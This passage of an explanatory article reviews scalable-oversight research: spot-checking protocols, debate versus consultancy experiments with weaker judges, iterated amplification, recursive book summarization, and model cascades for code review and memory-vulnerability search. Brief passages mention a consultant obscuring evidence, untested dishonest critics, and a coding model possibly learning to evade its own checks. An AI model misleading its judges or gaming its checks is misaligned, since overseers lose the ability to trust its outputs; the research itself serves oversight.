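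The protocol applies to a long computation that repeatedly consults a trusted source, such as a human judge or a database. The model supplies a claimed answer for each consultation, along with the final result. The overseer checks that the result follows from the claimed answers, then compares a few randomly chosen answers with the source.

A few random checks are enough only if the computation is robust, which means that changing a small share of the source's answers can't change the result. Suppose the model would have to misreport at least 5% of the answers to make the result wrong. Then 90 random checks would miss every misreported answer only about 1% of the time (0.95^90).

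The researchers tested this on recognizing handwritten digits. The trusted source was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote of its guesses over many random choices of six pixels. As the number of guesses grew from 256 to about 67 million, the overseer needed a median of only about 76 checks. At the largest size, the overseer's running time was 12% of the time needed to do the computation directly. The model proving the result took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

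In the running example, rewinding would work for the claim that fewer than 5% of the functions are flawed. The true figure is 1%, so almost 4% of the answers would have to change before the claim became false. Rewinding would not work for the claim that no function is flawed, because changing one answer out of 10,000 can change whether that claim is true. To catch one lie, the overseer would have to check nearly every function. The argument about the secret primes has the same weakness, because only one interval contains the factor.

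Prover-estimator debate also has trouble with this kind of claim, because a conclusion that depends on every function being sound is very unstable. So neither protocol solves the problem of finding one rare flaw. Both work best for conclusions supported by many pieces of evidence.

### Experiments with debate and consultancy

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The judge had to answer a question about a long story that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites Khan and colleagues (2024) among the experiments in which debate did better than consultancy under these conditions. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text. So some of the advantage came from debaters quoting the right passage, which doesn't show that debate helps a judge find mistakes in an argument.

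*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than alone on questions about texts they could not see, but the results were mixed when they had the same information as the debaters.

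Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant's answer is assigned. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always trusts it will be right only half the time. If the consultant can choose its own answer and is right 70% of the time, that judge will be right 70% of the time too. When Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose their answers, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions a 2023 experiment with human judges in which many errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

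### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids both problems because the judge sees the whole task and no model has to defend an answer it disagrees with. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. The same model also plays a critic, which decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its own view. After each has spoken twice, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argues for the same solution without a critic.

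The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the model has to infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones. This penalizes a judge who accepts everything. If 70% of the solutions were correct, such a judge would be right 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 41%.

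| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63%, 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
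| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. The critic's effect also depended on the judge's own tendencies. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it rejected too many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points, but also of wrong ones by 8.5 points.

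Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. The researchers suggest a procedure that needs less computation, in which one model answers, a critic comments once and the judge decides. Extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit, at least on the coding problems. When the judge heard from two separate consultants instead of one, its score didn't significantly improve in the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller one.

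### When a critic helps the judge

The researchers propose two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate brought no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, or only 0.7 points better. The strong model was better at checking than at solving in all five pairings, so this did not predict where debate would help.

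The judge also has to check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, it did so 88 to 100% of the time under both consultancy and debate. In the gpt-oss pairing, the share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, and in the smaller Qwen pairing from 67% to 53%. The judges in these two pairings tended to summarize the disagreement between proposer and critic instead of resolving it.

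In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. A judge who copied the critic would get the same result, so the scores alone don't show that the judges evaluated the objections. The transcripts suggest that they did, though a judge can work through a problem and still defer to the critic when the two disagree. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, not by inventing objections. Since the judges did about as well as the critics, flaws that the critics missed probably account for many of the remaining errors.

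The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. The researchers repeated the judging for the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge (the same 122B model that had acted as proposer and critic) and a simpler prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 with consultancy | Macro-F1 with debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7.3 |
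| 122B, original prompt | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 82.0% | 83.9% | 1.9 (not significant) |

The scores with debate hardly changed, while the scores with consultancy rose. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and do its own check, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject correct solutions. In some debates, the proposer and critic had both rightly accepted the solution, but the judge overruled them because it had invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

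Someone who trusts the 122B model could therefore use it as the judge and get nearly the same accuracy. A weaker judge is preferable when the strong model may not deserve trust, but the critic in this experiment was that same strong model. None of the critics had an incentive to mislead the judge, so the experiment shows that an honest critic can help a weaker judge but doesn't show that the judge could withstand a dishonest one. It also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which the researchers say do not directly apply to their protocol.

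Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models, and two of those pairings were the only ones tested on ARC-AGI-2. The results for the other two pairings don't rule out gains of about 3 to 5 points.

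The researchers' earlier work shows how much such experiments depend on accurate labels. On BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this difference to faults in the tasks and tests. One task asked for a date series that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the test required nine. Debaters who read the instructions carefully gave the right answer, and the judge's approval counted as an error. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

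### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification divides the question itself. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human overseer who trains a model with the help of copies of that model.

1. The overseer receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers it, and the overseer asks further subquestions in the same way.
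3. The overseer combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that combined answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. The overseer repeats the process with the improved model, which can now answer harder subquestions.

In one test task for iterated amplification, the model has to compute where a number ends up after a fixed rearrangement of 64 numbers is applied up to 64 times. A simple way to split the problem is to find where the number is after half of the rearrangements, and then where the other half takes it from there. In an idealized version of the training, a model that can follow one rearrangement learns to follow two, then four, and reaches 64 after six rounds without ever being shown the answer for 64.

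The overseer's time is scarce, so a second model learns to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers. On five artificial tasks, amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program played the overseer in all five, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up real questions.

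In debate, the model that answers a subquestion is rewarded for winning the argument about the main question. In amplification, a separate copy answers the subquestion and has no side to defend. This removes one reason to mislead the overseer, but it also removes the opponent that would point out a mistake or an omission.

### Questions that nobody asks

Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document that the overseer hasn't read in full. The overseer might split this into subquestions about cost, security and the schedule. If the largest risk is that only one supplier makes a certain part, and none of the subquestions leads to suppliers, the final answer will leave out that risk, however well the overseer combines the subanswers.

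The losses compound, as in a cascade. Suppose the overseer's subquestions about the 10,000 functions cover 80 of the 100 flaws, and the copies notice 70% of those, or 56. If two rounds of combining the answers each keep 90% of the flaws, about 45 remain.

The overseer can avoid losses in combining if it only wants a list, because a program can join lists without dropping anything. Losses from unasked questions are harder to avoid. The overseer could ask the model which subquestions to ask, and Christiano and colleagues expect that to become possible with very capable models. Until then, training may make the omissions worse, because the model learns to reproduce the combined answer. If that answer never mentions a certain kind of flaw, the model may learn to leave out such flaws even if it would have noticed them on its own.

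Some flaws also become hidden when the overseer splits the program. If one function returns a time in seconds and another expects milliseconds, each can look correct to a copy that sees only that function. A cascade that reads functions separately has the same problem. The running example avoids it only because each flaw is assumed to lie within a single function.

### Details lost in book summaries

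Recursive summarization is a simplified form of amplification in which a program decides how to split the task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries until only one remained. People provided example summaries and compared the model's attempts. Because they could do this without reading the book, each example was more than 50 times cheaper.

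The model had to shorten the text by a factor of about five to ten at each step. If it shortens a text eightfold three times, 200,000 words become about 390, so it has to drop most details. People judged each summary only against the text the model had received. A summary of other summaries could therefore get a high rating even if an earlier step had dropped the most important event. A reader could trace a false statement in the final summary back through the steps to the original passage, but a missing event leaves no statement to trace.

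The researchers tested the finished system on 40 popular books from 2020, each of which two people had read and summarized. On average, the best model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, although just over 5% of them received 6 out of 7 points, a score that human summaries also sometimes received. The model's summaries often left out important details, and they scored lower than the summaries from any single step because errors accumulated across the steps.

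Another test gives some idea of how much the last step lost. A separate model answered questions about books and films using only the summaries. It scored 21.0 for overlap with the correct answers when it used the last set of summaries before the final one, and 18.5 when it used only the final summary. The final summary is shorter, so some loss is unavoidable.

Wu and colleagues also describe details that look unimportant when the model reads them. A clue in a mystery novel may matter only because of a later chapter. Small signs of growing love or resentment can form a major theme, although each is too minor for its own chapter's summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that someone had asked for her hand in marriage. A later step could correct this error if another summary contradicted it,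 but it could not restore a clue that no summary mentioned.

### Does splitting a task make it easier to check?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The paper also works out in theory when several small checks are better than one large one. As with repeated checks of one candidate, adding checks gives better protection against false claims but rejects more true ones, and it leaves less time for each check. In a matrix multiplication example, five small checks met the required error rates, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort did not. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, how demanding each check would be for a person.

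The matrix example works because a known test catches even one wrong number in the result at least half the time. Many tasks have no such test. The paper also considers an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, the organizer needs about 600 random picks for a 95% chance of finding the conflict, three times as many checks as going through every requirement once.

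The earlier results from Fox and colleagues on medical notes and from Chen, Chen and colleagues on word lists are more encouraging, because models did better when they checked items one at a time. But those items came from a list that already existed or that the model could copy from a text. Neither experiment required anyone to think of the right questions about an unfamiliar program, which is the harder part of amplification.

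### The three schemes side by side

The table applies all three schemes to the program with 10,000 functions and 100 flaws. Its flaw counts depend on the rates assumed above. In the last row, a stronger model has written the program. The debate critic is assumed to improve along with the author, while the judge and the amplification overseer stay the same.

| | Cascade | Debate | Iterated amplification |
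|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | the weak model | a strong critic | copies of the model in training, guided by the overseer's subquestions |
| Who decides | the strong model | a weaker judge, after hearing both sides | the overseer, who combines the answers |
| What limits recall | the 60 flaws that the weak model never proposes | the 30 flaws that the critic doesn't notice, and those it can't demonstrate to the judge | flaws that no subquestion covers, that the copies miss or that a summary drops |
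| What limits precision | false candidates that the strong model accepts, especially where both models make the same mistake | false objections that the judge upholds | wrong answers from the copies that the overseer doesn't notice |
| Real flaws in the final list | 36 | 56 | 45 |
| What worsens as the overseen system gets stronger | the weak model finds a smaller share of the flaws, so more of its candidates are false | the judge finds it harder to follow the dispute and to reject a persuasive but false argument | the overseer's subquestions cover a smaller share of the flaws, and wrong answers are harder to notice |

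## Cascades in code review and vulnerability search

Developers already use models to look for flaws in real programs, so there is some evidence about recall outside experiments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding model Codex. It reads every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. The reviewer is the proposer, and the programmer who reads its comments is the verifier. Unlike CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier critic, the reviewer can look through the whole codebase and run code.

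### Why OpenAI's reviewer reports less than it could

Programmers tend to bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision. They give the expected value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real flaw saves the programmer 120 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes of damage, mostly in lost trust. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. In the running example, only 20% of the weak model's candidates are real, so the programmer would lose an average of 2 minutes per candidate by reading its list. Reading the verified list would save about 85 minutes per candidate.

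Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite choice for the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training a model to write code. No programmer reads those results, so a false alarm does little harm, but a missed mistake may reward the model for bad code. If verification takes no time and a false alarm wastes 1 minute instead of 20, the break-even probability falls from 21% to less than 1%. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer the programmer's intent. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs, partly because the coding model might learn to write overly cautious code to pass its checks.

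The proposer in a cascade is closer to the training-time checker, because a strong model reads its list before any person does. A team that put a strong verifier behind OpenAI's deployed reviewer would probably want to make the reviewer less selective first. The team could do this without retraining, because the reviewer follows instructions about how much to report, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many as it can.

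### What the reviewer's figures measure

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on people's code and that oversight has not weakened much, though they acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests may differ.

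The 46% figure is only a rough measure of precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change. It does at least reflect whether people found the comments useful, but it contains no information about the 64% of pull requests on which the reviewer made no comment.

Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. Agarwal added a critic from another model family to reduce this risk. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, but say there is no clean way to measure this directly.

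Another test measured how recall depends on the reviewer's computing budget. The test set consisted of human-confirmed comments from an earlier version of the reviewer. Even with a small fraction of the computation that Codex used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. The reviewer found more of the known issues in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank.

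Like other sets of known issues, this one leaves out flaws that nobody noticed. The bias is probably stronger than usual here, because the earlier reviewer had to find an issue before anyone could confirm it. A flaw that every version of Codex overlooks could not enter the set. The true difference between human and Codex code may therefore be larger than the test measured.

Trębacz and colleagues mention that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, an observation that does concern missed flaws. This is encouraging, but other changes over the same period may explain it, and later fixes reveal only the flaws that someone runs into. They also warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

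### Small models in a large search

A search for security vulnerabilities usually covers far more code than a review of one change. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, November 2026) reported a search of more than 4,000 open-source projects for memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. The search needed no frontier model until the verification stage.

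Rule-based programs proposed the candidates. Some searched a project's history for security fixes that developers had applied in one place but not to similar code elsewhere. Others looked for risky patterns, such as a copy whose length depends on outside input. A small decision model, which returns a score instead of text, then ranked the candidates. Stronger models and people investigated those near the top, and a candidate counted as a finding only if running the code reproduced the error. The search produced 187 confirmed findings.

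The decision model, Intern-Decision-4B, is a poor judge by itself. It scored a vulnerable function above an unrelated safe one 73% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. It scored a vulnerable function above the repaired version of the same function only 56% of the time. In one case, the repair changed only one index in a loop, and the score fell from 0.307 to 0.294.

De Wachter and colleagues mostly used the scores to rank candidates, because using them to accept or reject candidates had lost real flaws. In an early test with 8 confirmed bugs, the best cascade of two model judgements kept only 3. A design that combined a fixed rule with one question to the model kept all 8 and removed 56% of the false alarms, but the researchers chose it after seeing all 8 bugs, so its result is optimistic. Ranking sets no explicit cutoff, but in practice there is still one, because reviewers only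 have time to investigate the candidates near the top.

To measure recall, the researchers took 75 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in projects where they had no findings of their own. They restored each project to its state just before the fix and ran the search.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The function is in the code that the search covers | 72 | 3 |
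| A rule-based program flags it | 29 | 43 |
| It survives the limit on candidates per project | 18 | 11 |
| The model ranks it in the project's top 25 | 16 | 2 |

If reviewers read 25 candidates per project, they could confirm up to 16 of the 75 flaws, or 21%. With the same lists in random order, they could confirm about 11. Across lists of 10, 25 and 40 candidates, the model's ranking did 1.3 to 1.4 times as well as chance. Even a perfect ranking would raise the total only to 18, because the rule-based programs had already missed 43. These programs flagged 18 of 41 flaws in which a program writes outside its permitted memory, but only 2 of 8 in which a program uses memory after releasing it.

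The model's top 10 on lists from the main search contained 7.5 times as many confirmed findings as a random order would. De Wachter and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound. They included only lists with at least one confirmed finding, and the reviewers had read those lists from the top, so a real flaw near the bottom was unlikely to be confirmed.

### Why 187 findings say little about recall

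The 187 findings would be an excellent result if the projects contained 200 such flaws and a poor one if they contained 10,000. Searching twice as many similar projects would roughly double the number of findings without changing recall.

Dividing the 187 vulnerabilities found by the search's 21% recall would give a total of about 880, or between 600 and 1,560 given the 95% interval of 12 to 31% for recall. This assumes that reviewers read the top 25 candidates in every project and recognized every real flaw among them. It also assumes that unknown flaws are as easy to find as the 75 that somebody had already reported. If either assumption is wrong, the total is probably higher. De Wachter and colleagues don't make this estimate and describe the number of missed vulnerabilities as unknown.

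Larger counts have the same limitation. De Wachter and colleagues cite an OpenAI run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel for about $1,280 each. These figures are useful for judging cost and the state of the kernel, but they don't show what share of its vulnerabilities the run found.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The search by De Wachter and colleagues found nothing in mature, heavily fuzzed projects. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it fails. A different system found 19 new vulnerabilities in seven projects that had been fuzzed continuously for five to eight years. The two searches covered different projects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that finding nothing is weak evidence that mature code is sound.

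### Proposing widely and confirming by running the code

That second system, Revelio, divides the work in almost the same way as the cascade (Hou, Wang and colleagues, *REVELIO*, 2026). A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads every source file several times with different instructions and proposes possible memory errors. After removing duplicates and implausible candidates, Revelio passes the highest-ranked ones to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tries to construct an input that triggers the error. The final check is a sanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory use while a program runs. Finding the 19 vulnerabilities cost about $300 in total.

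In 100 projects with one known vulnerability each, Revelio found 69 of the known vulnerabilities and raised no false alarms by the researchers' definition. Three general-purpose coding agents running stronger models found 53, 39 and 31, and 28 to 60% of their reports were invalid. Revelio also confirmed 106 vulnerabilities outside the known set.

The 69% may overstate how well Revelio would do in a full search, because it was given the file that contained the known flaw. Hou and colleagues argue that a full scan would have found the same flaws, but that seems to require equally thorough work on every file. The benchmark runs cost about $16 per project for a single file, whereas full scans of projects with up to 911,000 lines of code cost about $43 each. Revelio's cost per confirmed vulnerability was similar to that of the other agents, but it found more vulnerabilities and spent about $1,590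 in total, compared with $890 for the best of the other agents. Some of its advantage may therefore come from more computation.

In a smaller test on ten projects, Hou and colleagues changed which model did each job. Haiku in both stages found 3 of the 10 known flaws, Sonnet in both stages found 8, and Haiku followed by Sonnet found 9. With so few flaws, the difference between 8 and 9 is too small to be meaningful, but the drop to 3 is much larger. Haiku proposed at least 9 of the flaws in the mixed run, so it was probably good enough as a proposer, and the Haiku-only run failed mainly at constructing the inputs. Recall depended heavily on the second stage, unlike in the running example. It also rose with the number of candidates passed on, from 6 flaws with only the top candidate to 9 with the top five.

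### True findings that execution cannot confirm

A failing run is a witness in Marro and colleagues' sense, because it proves the error regardless of which model proposed it. Relying on failing runs also removes much of the risk that the proposer and verifier share a mistake, since the sanitizer doesn't depend on either model's judgement. A run without a failure proves very little, though, so a system that reports only findings confirmed by a failing run will discard some true ones.

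The clearest cases of flaws that Revelio can't confirm are those that don't involve memory. If a program lets any logged-in user read another user's invoices, it still runs normally, so the sanitizer detects nothing. Hou and colleagues exclude such logic flaws, along with some errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations. Revelio also can't confirm a flaw in code that no existing test program reaches, or in a project that it can't build. Even an ordinary memory error goes unconfirmed if Sonnet fails in five attempts to construct an input that triggers it.

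Suppose 60 of the 100 flaws in the running example are memory errors and 40 are logic flaws. The weak model finds 40% of each kind, so it proposes 24 memory errors and 16 logic flaws. If running the code confirms all 24 memory errors and nothing else, precision is 100%, but end-to-end recall is 24% instead of 36%. Rather than discard the 176 unconfirmed candidates, the programmer could give them to the strong model. At its original error rates, it would accept about 14 of the logic flaws and 8 false alarms. If the programmer kept these on a separate list, every entry on the confirmed list would still be a real flaw.

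Even confirmed errors require some human judgement. Hou and colleagues counted 19 vulnerabilities and excluded another 16 reproducible crashes because crashes of that type rarely have serious security consequences. They reported those crashes to the maintainers as ordinary bugs.

### Whether small models can find what Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, and reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Its main examples included a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. The security company AISLE responded the same day with Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave the relevant code to eight cheap or openly available models and reported that all of them, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, detected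 the FreeBSD flaw. AISLE sells a vulnerability search system that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind it, another recovered part of it, and a third declared the code robust. Fort acknowledges that they received only the vulnerable function, often with hints about what to consider, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full search. He argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search to such functions anyway.

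Critics objected that the models were tested on isolated code and that they raised false alarms. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find it in a haystack. Another reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They detected the vulnerability in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

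These two objections concern different parts of the cascade. Suppose a weak model flagged all 100 flawed functions in the running example and two thirds of the 9,900 sound ones. The strong model would have to check 6,700 functions, and the search would use 144,000 units, not far below the 200,000 needed for the strong model to read everything. It would confirm 90 flaws and accept 330 false alarms, a precision of 21%. Frequent false alarms therefore make the search inefficient and the final list unreliable, but they don't lower recall. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost identical to a flawed one. Testing on isolated code is the more serious problem for recall, because the test starts after the search has already reached the right function.

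Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this assumption matters. Semgrep gave five models the same two flaws, showing each flaw both within the whole file and as a single function, with eight runs for each combination. With the FreeBSD function alone, Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the flaw in all 24 runs. With the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only 2 of 24. Semgrep sells security tools, including ones that select code with fixed rules.

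The score of 2 out of 24 is too strict for judging a proposer. In another 7 runs, Opus 4.6 identified the right function after first reporting a different problem, and a cascade could have passed both candidates to its verifier. Counting those runs gives 9 out of 24. Given the whole OpenBSD file, Opus never mentioned the right function, while the open model Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned it in all eight runs. On the FreeBSD file, Qwen mentioned the right function only once. Pooling the two models' candidates would have covered both flaws, but two flaws are far too few to show how often pooling works. Semgrep used a simple prompt, so the results don't show what these models can do with the tools and repeated attempts that a full search system provides.

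### Where each test measures recall

The disagreement becomes easier to follow if proposal recall has two parts:

proposal recall = share of flaws whose code the model examines × share of those flaws that it then reports

Fort supplied the relevant code, which set the chance of reaching it to 100%, and measured only whether a model recognized the flaw, one flaw at a time. Anthropic's claim was about a search that included both steps. If a model examined only the functions flagged by the rule-based programs of De Wachter and colleagues, it would propose at most 39% of the flaws, even if it recognized every flaw it saw.

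| Test | What the search started from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD flaw | the flawed function | 8 of 8 models reported it |
| Semgrep, FreeBSD flaw | the flawed function | 24 of 24 runs of three frontier models |
| Semgrep, FreeBSD flaw | the file containing it | 9 of 24 runs, 2 of them as the main finding |
| Hou and colleagues | the file containing the flaw | 69 of 100 flaws confirmed |
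| De Wachter and colleagues | the whole project | 16 of 75 flaws in the top 25 |

The tests used different models, flaws and standards of success, so the decline from top to bottom doesn't measure how much each step loses. Someone could cite a real experiment for either 100% or 21% as the recall of small models.

A cheap model can avoid the selection problem by reading all the code. A week after his first post, Fort published *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scanner that AISLE ran on the complete FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. He reports that cheap models found real bugs this way without anyone choosing the code for them. This answers the critics much better than the original test did, because the search now has to find the relevant code as well as recognize the bug. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, later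 reported similar results with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open model GLM 5.1. Its author credits the system he built to organize the search, but two of his three models were not small.

In June 2026, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* described an independent rerun of AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models, both of which at first appeared to miss the known flaw. According to De Wachter and colleagues, the models had found it, but the finding was buried in false alarms until the author added a stage that checks whether outside input can reach the code. The author knew the flaw was there and kept looking, but someone searching for an unknown flaw would have had much less reason to continue.
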